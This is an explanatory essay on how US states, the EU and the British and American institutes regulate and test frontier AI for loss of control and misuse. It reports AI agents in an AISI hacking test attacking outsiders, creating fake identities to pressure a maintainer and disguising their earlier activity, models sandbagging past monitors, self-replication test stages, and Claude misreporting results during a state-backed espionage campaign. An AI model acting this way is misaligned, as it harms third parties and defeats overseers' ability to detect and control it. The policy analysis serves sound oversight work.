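The last example more naturally describes a model that deceives the people supervising it, though someone could perhaps read it as a person using AI to hide from the authorities. By including this example, Biden's officials stretched "dual-use" to cover loss of control. The definition still covered models with safeguards meant to block the dangerous abilities, so developers couldn't avoid it by adding safeguards.

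Companies building such models had to report their training runs, security and safety test results to the federal government. Until officials wrote a fuller technical definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is 100 times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips would need about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

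President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, one of Trump's 2026 orders repeats some of the revoked order's tasks but relies on voluntary cooperation and does not require licensing. State law still uses the revoked order's figure of 10²⁶ operations.

### SB 1047 and the veto

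California state senator Scott Wiener proposed much stronger rules in *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024). The bill's three sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group that organised a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI; Encode Justice, a youth group; and Economic Security California Action. The California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. OpenAI also opposed it, as Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*.

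Some legislators considered loss of control from the start. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who warned that people might lose control of autonomous systems, which could cause human extinction. The committee called the bill a strong framework for overseeing that danger and "the bare minimum" Californians should expect.

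The bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and make sure it could promptly shut down the model and every copy under its control. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", and could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of doing so. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. A small dedicated institution, the nine-member Board of Frontier Models, would have been created to approve changes to the thresholds.

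The critical harms included mass casualties from weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale caused by a model acting with limited human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. A prosecutor can't prove what an AI agent intended, but this wording lets a court ask what crime a person would have committed by doing the same thing, and then hold the developer financially responsible.

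The bill did not count escape from control as a critical harm in itself. Its shutdown rule addressed escape more directly than any definition could, because it would have required the developer to have a working way to stop the system.

Governor Gavin Newsom rejected the bill on 29 September in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, which could give people "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also thought the state should consider whether people were using an AI system in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want regulators to focus on use. But Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, a view much closer to that of Narayanan and Kapoor's opponents.

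His point about size has some support. DeepSeek-V3 came close to the best models of mid-2025 but used only about 3% of the bill's computing threshold. A year later, Newsom nevertheless signed a law with the same threshold.

### What California enacted instead

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for recommendations. In their final report in June 2025, they favoured transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Wiener put these into a new bill, and Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety, whose political arm had sponsored the earlier bill, called SB 53 a "weaker sequel".

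Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored the new bill too, this time with the Secure AI Project. Anthropic supported it, while Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53* (2025), described its approach as "very light-touch". SB 1047's shutdown requirement, release ban and board had gone, and legislators weakened SB 53 further before they passed it:

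- They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- They raised the revenue at which a developer counts as large from $100 million to $500 million.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They took away the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the law covers.
- They limited some of the incidents that developers must report to ones that had actually caused harm.

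An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The final law lowered the casualty threshold to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

A "catastrophic risk" in SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to harm on that scale in a single incident by doing one of three things:

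1. giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human supervision;
3. "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

Weapons assistance is misuse, and evasion is loss of control. Unsupervised crime could be either, since a criminal might release an agent on purpose or an agent might start stealing unprompted. The developer has to consider the risk in both cases, so nobody needs to determine what the agent was trying to do.

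### Following one's own rules

California's SB 53 requires any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish basic information about it on release. Those developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they measure and reduce catastrophic risks and when they involve third parties. The framework must cover the risk that a model gets around oversight while the company is using it internally. These developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

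The law gives this paperwork some force by requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks. If a company writes that it will test every new model for attempts to disable monitoring, and its staff skip the test to meet a launch date, the attorney general can sue. Before SB 53, breaking such a promise might have led only to bad publicity.

But the company decides what to promise, so it could set a low standard at the start or drop the test from its framework later, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days. The state can therefore enforce more rules against a developer that cares about safety than against a careless one.

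The civil penalty, *s* in the earlier deterrence inequality *p × s > g*, is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just large enough to count as a large developer. If skipping a safety test would save the company more than $1 million by bringing a launch forward, the fine wouldn't deter it even if punishment were certain. The real deterrent is probably larger than the fine, because the attorney general might bring several claims at once and few companies want a lawsuit about catastrophic risk. But the penalties apply only to large developers, so a start-up with enormous computing power and little revenue has reporting duties but faces no civil penalty for ignoring them.

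The state's ability to detect violations of SB 53 is also weak. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 does make whistleblowing easier. Companies can't punish employees responsible for managing safety risks who report a serious danger to the authorities, and large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

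### What a developer must report

A frontier developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

A developer has to report a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights if it causes death or bodily injury. It also has to report any harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, which can be more than $1 billion of property damage with nobody injured. If an incident injures nobody and does less damage than that, the developer has to report it only if a model used deception to get around the developer's controls, did so outside a test designed to provoke this, and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

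An agent that broke out of its developer's network and into another company's servers could fall outside all of these categories if it injured nobody, did less than $1 billion of damage and deceived no one at the developer. This makes it doubtful whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in.

The gap matters because Kapoor and Narayanan's case for learning from accidents depends on small accidents being reported. A rule that mostly covers injuries or enormous losses would miss much of that evidence. SB 1047 would have captured more of it. Developers would have had 72 hours to report incidents, including a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

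### New York and Illinois

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that they found posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* puts at 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* gives the original penalties as up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the act in December 2025, soon after the White House had ordered federal action against state AI laws. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), she signed the amended version in March 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

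The amendment, the New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, replaced most of the RAISE Act's text with language from California's law. It covers the same three kinds of catastrophic risk, uses the same computing threshold, and also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. It dropped the release ban and lowered the penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that matching California could make compliance easier for companies subject to both laws.

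New York kept some stricter rules. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and they must describe "in detail" how they handle each risk. The act also creates an office for frontier AI inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Large developers pay for the office, and they can't operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that identifies their owners and contacts. The office is partly a dedicated institution, since it has its own staff and budget but belongs to an established regulator. Under the act, a developer can still argue that another person or factor caused the harm, whereas a separate California law bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy.

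Illinois adopted the audit requirement that California had dropped. Under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Neither California's law nor New York's had such a requirement when he signed. The rest of SB 315 follows California's template, with New York's penalties and no right for private citizens to sue (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

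The Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) gives the law's deadlines as 72 hours for most incidents and 24 hours for those with an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the Secure AI Project and the state's emergency management agency shaped late amendments to the law. The X Radio reports that these amendments clarified who could be an auditor and what an audit should cover, and that legislators moved the start from 2027 to 2028. The duty to publish a safety framework also begins in 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

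Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls the audits a shift from self-reporting to verification. They should raise the chance of catching a company that ignores its own rules, which is the *p* in the deterrence inequality. But an Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the act and whether its internal controls work. If the company promised to test for attempts by a model to disable monitoring, the auditor can find out whether it ran the tests, but that doesn't establish whether the tests would catch a model that recognises them. SB 1047's auditors would also have checked compliance, but their audits could have been more demanding because that law required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm.

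### The EU AI Act

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Much of it follows European product-safety law, under which makers of toys, lifts and medical devices must meet safety requirements before selling their products. It bans a few uses of AI and puts heavy duties on others, such as screening job applicants, so most of it regulates AI by use, the approach Newsom wanted. ChatGPT became popular while legislators were negotiating the act, and they added separate rules for general-purpose models, which apply to the developer whatever its customers do with the model.

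The strictest of these rules cover models with "systemic risk", by which the act means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, for example to public health, safety or fundamental rights. Bengio and colleagues use the phrase for side effects of widespread adoption, such as job losses. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models trained with fewer operations.

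Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. Loss of control appears in a recital, not in the binding articles. The recital refers to unintended problems in controlling a model and aligning it with human intent. Recitals are introductory passages that help courts interpret a law but create no duties.

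The details are in a code of practice that independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Bengio chaired one of the drafting groups. The code's safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which is broader than the definition in Bengio's safety report.

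A provider that signs the code works through each of these risks in roughly the same way:

1. It gathers evidence from research, past incidents and experts.
2. It tests the model with the best available methods. For loss of control, it considers whether the model could evade oversight, whether it tends to, and what access it would have in use.
3. It works out how harm might come about, and estimates how likely and how severe it would be.
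4. It compares the result with risk levels that it set in advance, leaving a margin for error, and decides whether the risk is acceptable.
5. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards, or restricts, delays or withdraws the model.

The questions in the second step closely match the three conditions for loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*: capability, tendency and opportunity. The provider must report on all this to the AI Office, a Commission unit set up in 2024, and must usually involve outside evaluators. As in California, the provider chooses what level of risk is acceptable, but in the EU it must also defend that choice to officials who can overrule it.

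The code's deadlines for a first incident report range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other kinds of harm. The deadline is five days for a serious security breach, which under the code includes a model copying out its own weights, and it applies even if nobody has been injured.

Signing is voluntary, but a provider that refuses must show in some other way that it meets its duties under the act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

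### The AI Office's powers

The rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Acting through the AI Office, it can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to test it, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also order a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability on the European market, or have the model withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

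| Law | First report of a serious incident | Maximum fine | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 72 hours | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat violations | Annual audit from 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 15 days | $1 million per violation | None required |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | None required |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Annual audit from 2028 |
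| EU AI Act and code | 2 to 15 days | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million | Outside evaluators in most cases |

Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sought fines only after a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, though the fines look severe, at $10 million for a first violation involving the cheapest model the bill covered.

The EU's powers are only months old, so there is little enforcement to judge them by. The Commission may also hesitate to order an American company to withdraw a popular model, especially based on a disputed test for deception. But the power to recall products can still influence companies that never face a recall, because they know officials might ask to see their evidence.

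The European rules apply mainly to models that a company places on the market, so it is less clear how they apply to models it uses only internally. California's rules expressly cover internal use. This difference matters for loss of control because an agent can escape while its developer is still testing it.

### Has ordinary regulation absorbed loss of control?

One can read these laws as a success for ordinary regulation. Legislators in three states and the EU wrote a danger that once concerned mainly the alignment field into statutes and official guidance, alongside bioweapons and hacking. They did so without a treaty or a new theory of machine intentions. SB 53 consists largely of policies that Narayanan and Kapoor recommended. They are among the people most sceptical of extraordinary measures, and California used their proposals to address the danger that their opponents fear most.

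A less generous reading is that American legislators named the danger but did little about it. SB 53 lists evasion of control as a harm, which SB 1047 did not, but it lacks SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. A company in California that thinks its new model might escape has to assess the risk, follow whatever procedure it has adopted and avoid misleading the public. The law sets no minimum standard for containing the model.

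Supporters of the laws could rightly answer that weapons assistance is treated just as lightly, so legislators were cautious about regulating AI in general and did not overlook loss of control in particular. But the same paperwork requirements leave a larger gap for loss of control. If a developer's disclosures fail to prevent misuse, other laws and defences remain. Someone who uses a model to help make a pathogen still has to buy DNA and equipment, and police can arrest him. When an agent escapes from its developer's computers, the developer's controls have already failed, and people outside the company may not know until the agent reaches another company's systems.

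The less generous reading of the American laws is more accurate. The European rules come closer to treating loss of control the way product law treats other serious hazards, because officials can examine the evidence themselves and take a model off the market. To use these powers well, the AI Office needs staff who can tell a convincing test of a frontier model from a poor one, but most people with that skill work for the companies it regulates.

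## The British and American AI safety institutes

Britain already employs the kind of experts the European AI Office needs, but they have no legal power over the companies whose models they test. Rishi Sunak's government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when it hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. Ministers wanted government scientists to examine the most capable models so that officials wouldn't have to rely on developers' claims about what the models could do. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* calls it the world's first publicly backed AI safety institute. Its original remit ranged from bias and misinformation to people losing control of AI, a risk ministers considered unlikely but extreme. The Biden administration announced an American counterpart the same month and placed it inside NIST, the federal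 standards agency.

Both governments took the word "safety" out of the names in 2025.

### The new names and priorities

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute (AISI) at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he promised to protect people from "those who would look to use AI against our institutions". The release listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all forms of misuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, and the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change".

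The announcement didn't mention loss of control. Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee with much the same list, but added a warning from Bengio's safety report that risks might also come "from the models themselves". He said other parts of his department would deal with bias.

In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute pointed to the UK institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory. It saw this as a move towards using frontier AI in defence, where weaknesses in the models could themselves threaten national security.

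The American change went further. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" justified "under the guise of national security". The centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for hidden backdoors in adversaries' AI systems and resist foreign rules that burdened American companies.

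The American list also omitted loss of control, although Biden's executive order had listed evasion of human oversight alongside weapons and hacking. Officials may have left it out because the list covered "demonstrable" risks, and in mid-2025 the evidence for loss of control still came mostly from laboratories.

### Tests of self-replication

AISI kept studying loss of control after its name changed. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, has a section on the subject. One of the two abilities the section examines is self-replication, in which a model makes copies of itself without being asked. A model that could do this across the internet would be hard to switch off, because its operators would have to find every copy.

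AISI's RepliBench is a set of 20 tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself, and AISI tracked results on 11 of them. The tests cover four stages: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, starting a copy, and keeping it running. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

A real escape would require every stage to work in turn. If a model succeeded at each of *k* stages with probability *p*, and the stages were independent, its chance of completing them all would be

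pᵏ

With four stages, the chance of a complete escape is about 6 in a million when *p* is 5% and about 13% when *p* is 60%. The calculation shows how quickly this chance can rise as the separate skills improve, but neither figure is a forecast. AISI tested simplified tasks in controlled settings, and the best models were much weaker at the later stages than at obtaining money and computing power. A model in the real world would also have to avoid detection.

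AISI thought the models of 2025 were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions, and it had seen no evidence of one trying unprompted. It also examined sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test and so appears less dangerous than it is. Models could do this when researchers told them to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. AISI then searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for models that had decided to sandbag on their own. It found none, though a few models noticed they were in a test and acted differently. The search looked for models that wrote down their intention to sandbag, so it could have missed one that did not.

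The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI was studying whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour. In May 2026, AISI published a report on whether AI systems would become harder to oversee.

### Staff, money and alignment grants

The institute also grew. In its annual report for 2025–26, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 models. The department's 2025 budget settlement included £240 million for AISI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, or about £60 million a year if spread evenly over the settlement's four years. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges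 more funding to guard against AI risks*.

Some of the money pays for research on alignment. The Alignment Project made its first grants in February 2026, a year after the renaming. According to AISI, the project supports 60 pieces of research with a total of £27 million, an average of £450,000 each. The money comes from several funders, not only the government. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, described the purpose of the research as developing systems that follow people's goals "without unintended or harmful behaviours" (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). He was replying to a parliamentary question about how his department defined loss of control, but he did not give a definition.

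The institute's leadership reflects both concerns. Adam Beaumont, who became interim director in 2025, had been chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* predicted that his appointment would cement the focus on national security. Bengio, who has warned about loss of control for years, is on the advisory board, according to AISI.

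The British work on loss of control therefore grew after the government chose a name that suggested misuse. It's less clear whether this work grew as a share of the institute's effort, since the staff and budget figures cover everything AISI does. Work on misuse also expanded, with the new criminal misuse team and increasingly difficult hacking tests.

### The 122 runs

AISI's most striking evidence about loss of control came from a test designed to measure misuse. In July 2026 it was comparing two simulated computer networks used to test how well models can hack. Agents running on seven models had to solve a security puzzle on their own, over 122 runs. Staff left the agents connected to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to see the most the models could do.

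In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the puzzle and acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure a maintainer, and when somebody publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it judged that several attempts had nearly succeeded and that careful people, rather than technical barriers, had stopped them.

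The table's 21% misbehavior rate for Mythos 5 isn't reliable. Most of the actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent. Later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier run had left online, so the runs weren't independent. The other five models' clean record is weak evidence too. By the statistical rule of three, no cases in 44 runs is compatible with a true rate of nearly 7%.

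AISI itself contributed to the incident. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the puzzle within the rules. Staff also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because they didn't think models trained by their developers to behave well needed that instruction. But some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the puzzle properly. AISI doesn't yet know to what extent the agents understood they were dealing with real people.

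Nobody intended the attacks, so they weren't misuse. Whether they were a loss of control depends on how easily AISI could have stopped them. The agents were easy to stop once somebody noticed them. AISI ended every run within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, and none of the agents tried to break out of its closed environment. But the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no system for monitoring the tests as they ran.

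AISI is now adding live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, the sort of ordinary engineering that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. These measures would probably have prevented most of what happened in July. The agent's attempt to disguise its earlier activity is more worrying, because monitoring works less well against an agent that hides what it is doing.

The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators suspected stories of rogue agents were a stunt to make the developers' products look powerful. That explanation fits AISI poorly, because the institute has no model to sell and published an account of its own mistakes. It also intends to have METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review the incident independently.

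The government's public language changed after the summer. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers named loss of control as one of the dangers they would consider when strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect services such as hospitals and utilities. AISI is also working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents. In this case a dedicated institution is advising on ordinary regulation, so the two approaches can support each other.

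### The American centre

The American centre has had a harder time. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. By October the centre had its third name in three years, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after President Trump ordered officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

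OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the original institute test their major models before and after release. Since the first renaming, much of the centre's published work has concerned foreign models and misuse. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a test it had developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions that someone might ask for good or bad reasons. Scale tried them on roughly 30 models, which generally answered with about 50% accuracy. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question was dual-use.

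The centre resumed work on loss of control that autumn. It wrote ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency for developers whose agents act without instruction and undermine human oversight during training or testing. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the steps include watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, confirming that agents are contained before they resume work, and telling the government. The practices adapt methods that security teams already use after a cyberattack.

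NIST's consortium of outside partners made a similar shift. In May 2026, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* listed six working groups, on subjects such as testing, bias, and chemical and biological security, but none specifically about agents. By October the consortium had a group working on monitoring and containing agents.

By then the summer's incidents had made loss of control a "demonstrable" risk in Lutnick's sense. They can't be the whole explanation, because the White House had called for guidance on AI incidents in July 2025 and NIST had held a workshop on the subject in May 2026, both before the break-in at Hugging Face.

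One guidance document and one working group are not a large programme. Outsiders can't tell how much the centre tests for loss of control, because it has stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular models. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that the administration could soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think the connection could bring the centre more money and influence.

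Such changes are easy because the centre has no law of its own. It still had none in June 2026, when the House science committee advanced a bill to write it into statute, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. Other bills would give the centre powers over developers.

### Access by agreement

Neither institute can compel a company to hand over a model or stop it from releasing one. AISI has voluntary access agreements with the major developers, and the American centre relies on voluntary agreements too. This arrangement has advantages. Developers let AISI test models with the safety filters off, and Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed many of the weaknesses AISI found in their models before releasing them. Companies might be less open if they expected officials to use the results against them.

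Voluntary access is least reliable when the government needs it most, because a developer that is behind schedule or worried about what a test might reveal can offer less time or an older version of the model. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still depend entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from evaluators they choose. AISI's tests are an exception, but they also require the developer's agreement.

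The same weakness affects information about accidents. The March question to Narayan was how AISI would learn systematically about incidents involving AI in critical infrastructure. He replied that AISI worked closely with developers, and he didn't mention any duty to report. In October the government began looking at how organisations could report serious incidents and near misses.

Governments can still pressure companies in other ways, as American officials did when they asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. In Britain, Narayan could only appeal to the developers. "If you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", he told them in October. He also promised to legislate "wherever necessary", but the measures he announced that day did not include a power to block a release.

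## Hacking by people who use AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign in which people chose the victims and approved the break-ins. That makes it a clear case of misuse, unlike the July 2026 incident in which AISI's agents attacked strangers though nobody wanted them to. The campaign is therefore a fair test of whether ordinary law can deal with misuse by punishing the culprits.

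### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. Over the next ten days the company traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It named the attackers GTG-1002 and concluded with "high confidence" that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group. They targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

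Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack, such as whether to break in and which data to take. In one example Claude spent two to six hours on a victim's database, and a person then spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. If people do only a fraction *h* of the work, the same staff can get through

1 ÷ h

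times as much of it. With *h* between 10 and 20%, that is five to ten times as much. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave a figure at the upper end in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He thought the campaign would otherwise have needed about ten people.

Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers these errors a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

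The operators lied to Claude about why they wanted the work done, and each task looked legitimate on its own. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a model cannot reliably judge a request's purpose. But Anthropic could watch the accounts over time, and it eventually detected the group from its sustained activity. A developer can therefore sometimes detect misuse that its model fails to refuse, if the model runs on computers the developer controls.

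### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Almost everything public about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which sells the product involved. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces other organisations use to look for the same attackers in their own networks. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* makes the same complaint. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the traces privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, gave the company credit for disclosing the attacks but said that outsiders still couldn't tell which tasks AI had speeded up.

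Anthropic also corrected its public summary a day after publishing it. It had first written that Claude made thousands of requests per second, but Claude had made thousands in total at the peak, often several per second. After Senator Chris Murphy reacted to the incident, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", according to The Stack. LeCun meant companies that want rules to suit themselves.

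The evidence against China is plausible but incomplete. Klein told CyberScoop that the hackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese groups, and that the targets would have interested China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers mostly kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he couldn't reveal all the evidence. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose owner was likely to catch them, and suggested that they wanted to be seen.

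These doubts are mostly about how much Claude contributed. Klein himself said the hardest part was building the software that directed Claude, which people did. The 80 to 90% figure is best read as a company's estimate of Claude's share of the work that remained once the software existed. None of the critics suggested that Claude had started the attacks by itself.

### Teenagers in Japan and spies abroad

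Anthropic's report mentions no arrests or charges. Criminal law does little to deter hackers who work for a government and stay in their own country. In the deterrence inequality *p × s > g*, their chance of punishment, *p*, is close to zero because that government has no reason to prosecute them for doing their job. China also doesn't extradite its own citizens.

Prosecutors can charge a hacker abroad and wait for him to travel, which occasionally works. In July 2025 Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, a Chinese man whom the United States accuses of hacking for Chinese state security. Fox News describes a similar case in which American prosecutors charged a Ukrainian woman with helping Russian-backed hackers attack critical infrastructure. She appeared in court, but the State Department had to resort to offering up to $10 million for information on others linked to one of the groups.

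Police have done much better against ordinary criminals who live where they can be arrested. In December 2025, Tokyo police arrested a 17-year-old from Osaka over the theft of about 7.25 million membership records from an internet café chain, according to Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025). ChatGPT had helped him write the program used in the theft. He admitted the charges and told investigators that finding weaknesses in systems was fun.

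The Record's *Japanese teen arrested over cyberattack that disrupted anime streaming service* covers a 15-year-old suspected of cancelling more than 46,000 subscriptions, again with a program made using ChatGPT. In a third case, The Jordan Times reported that police suspected three boys aged 14 to 16 of using ChatGPT to help them hack a mobile phone network and sell at least 2,500 fraudulent contracts. Police arrested two of the boys under Japan's law against unauthorised computer access, which applies regardless of who or what wrote the program.

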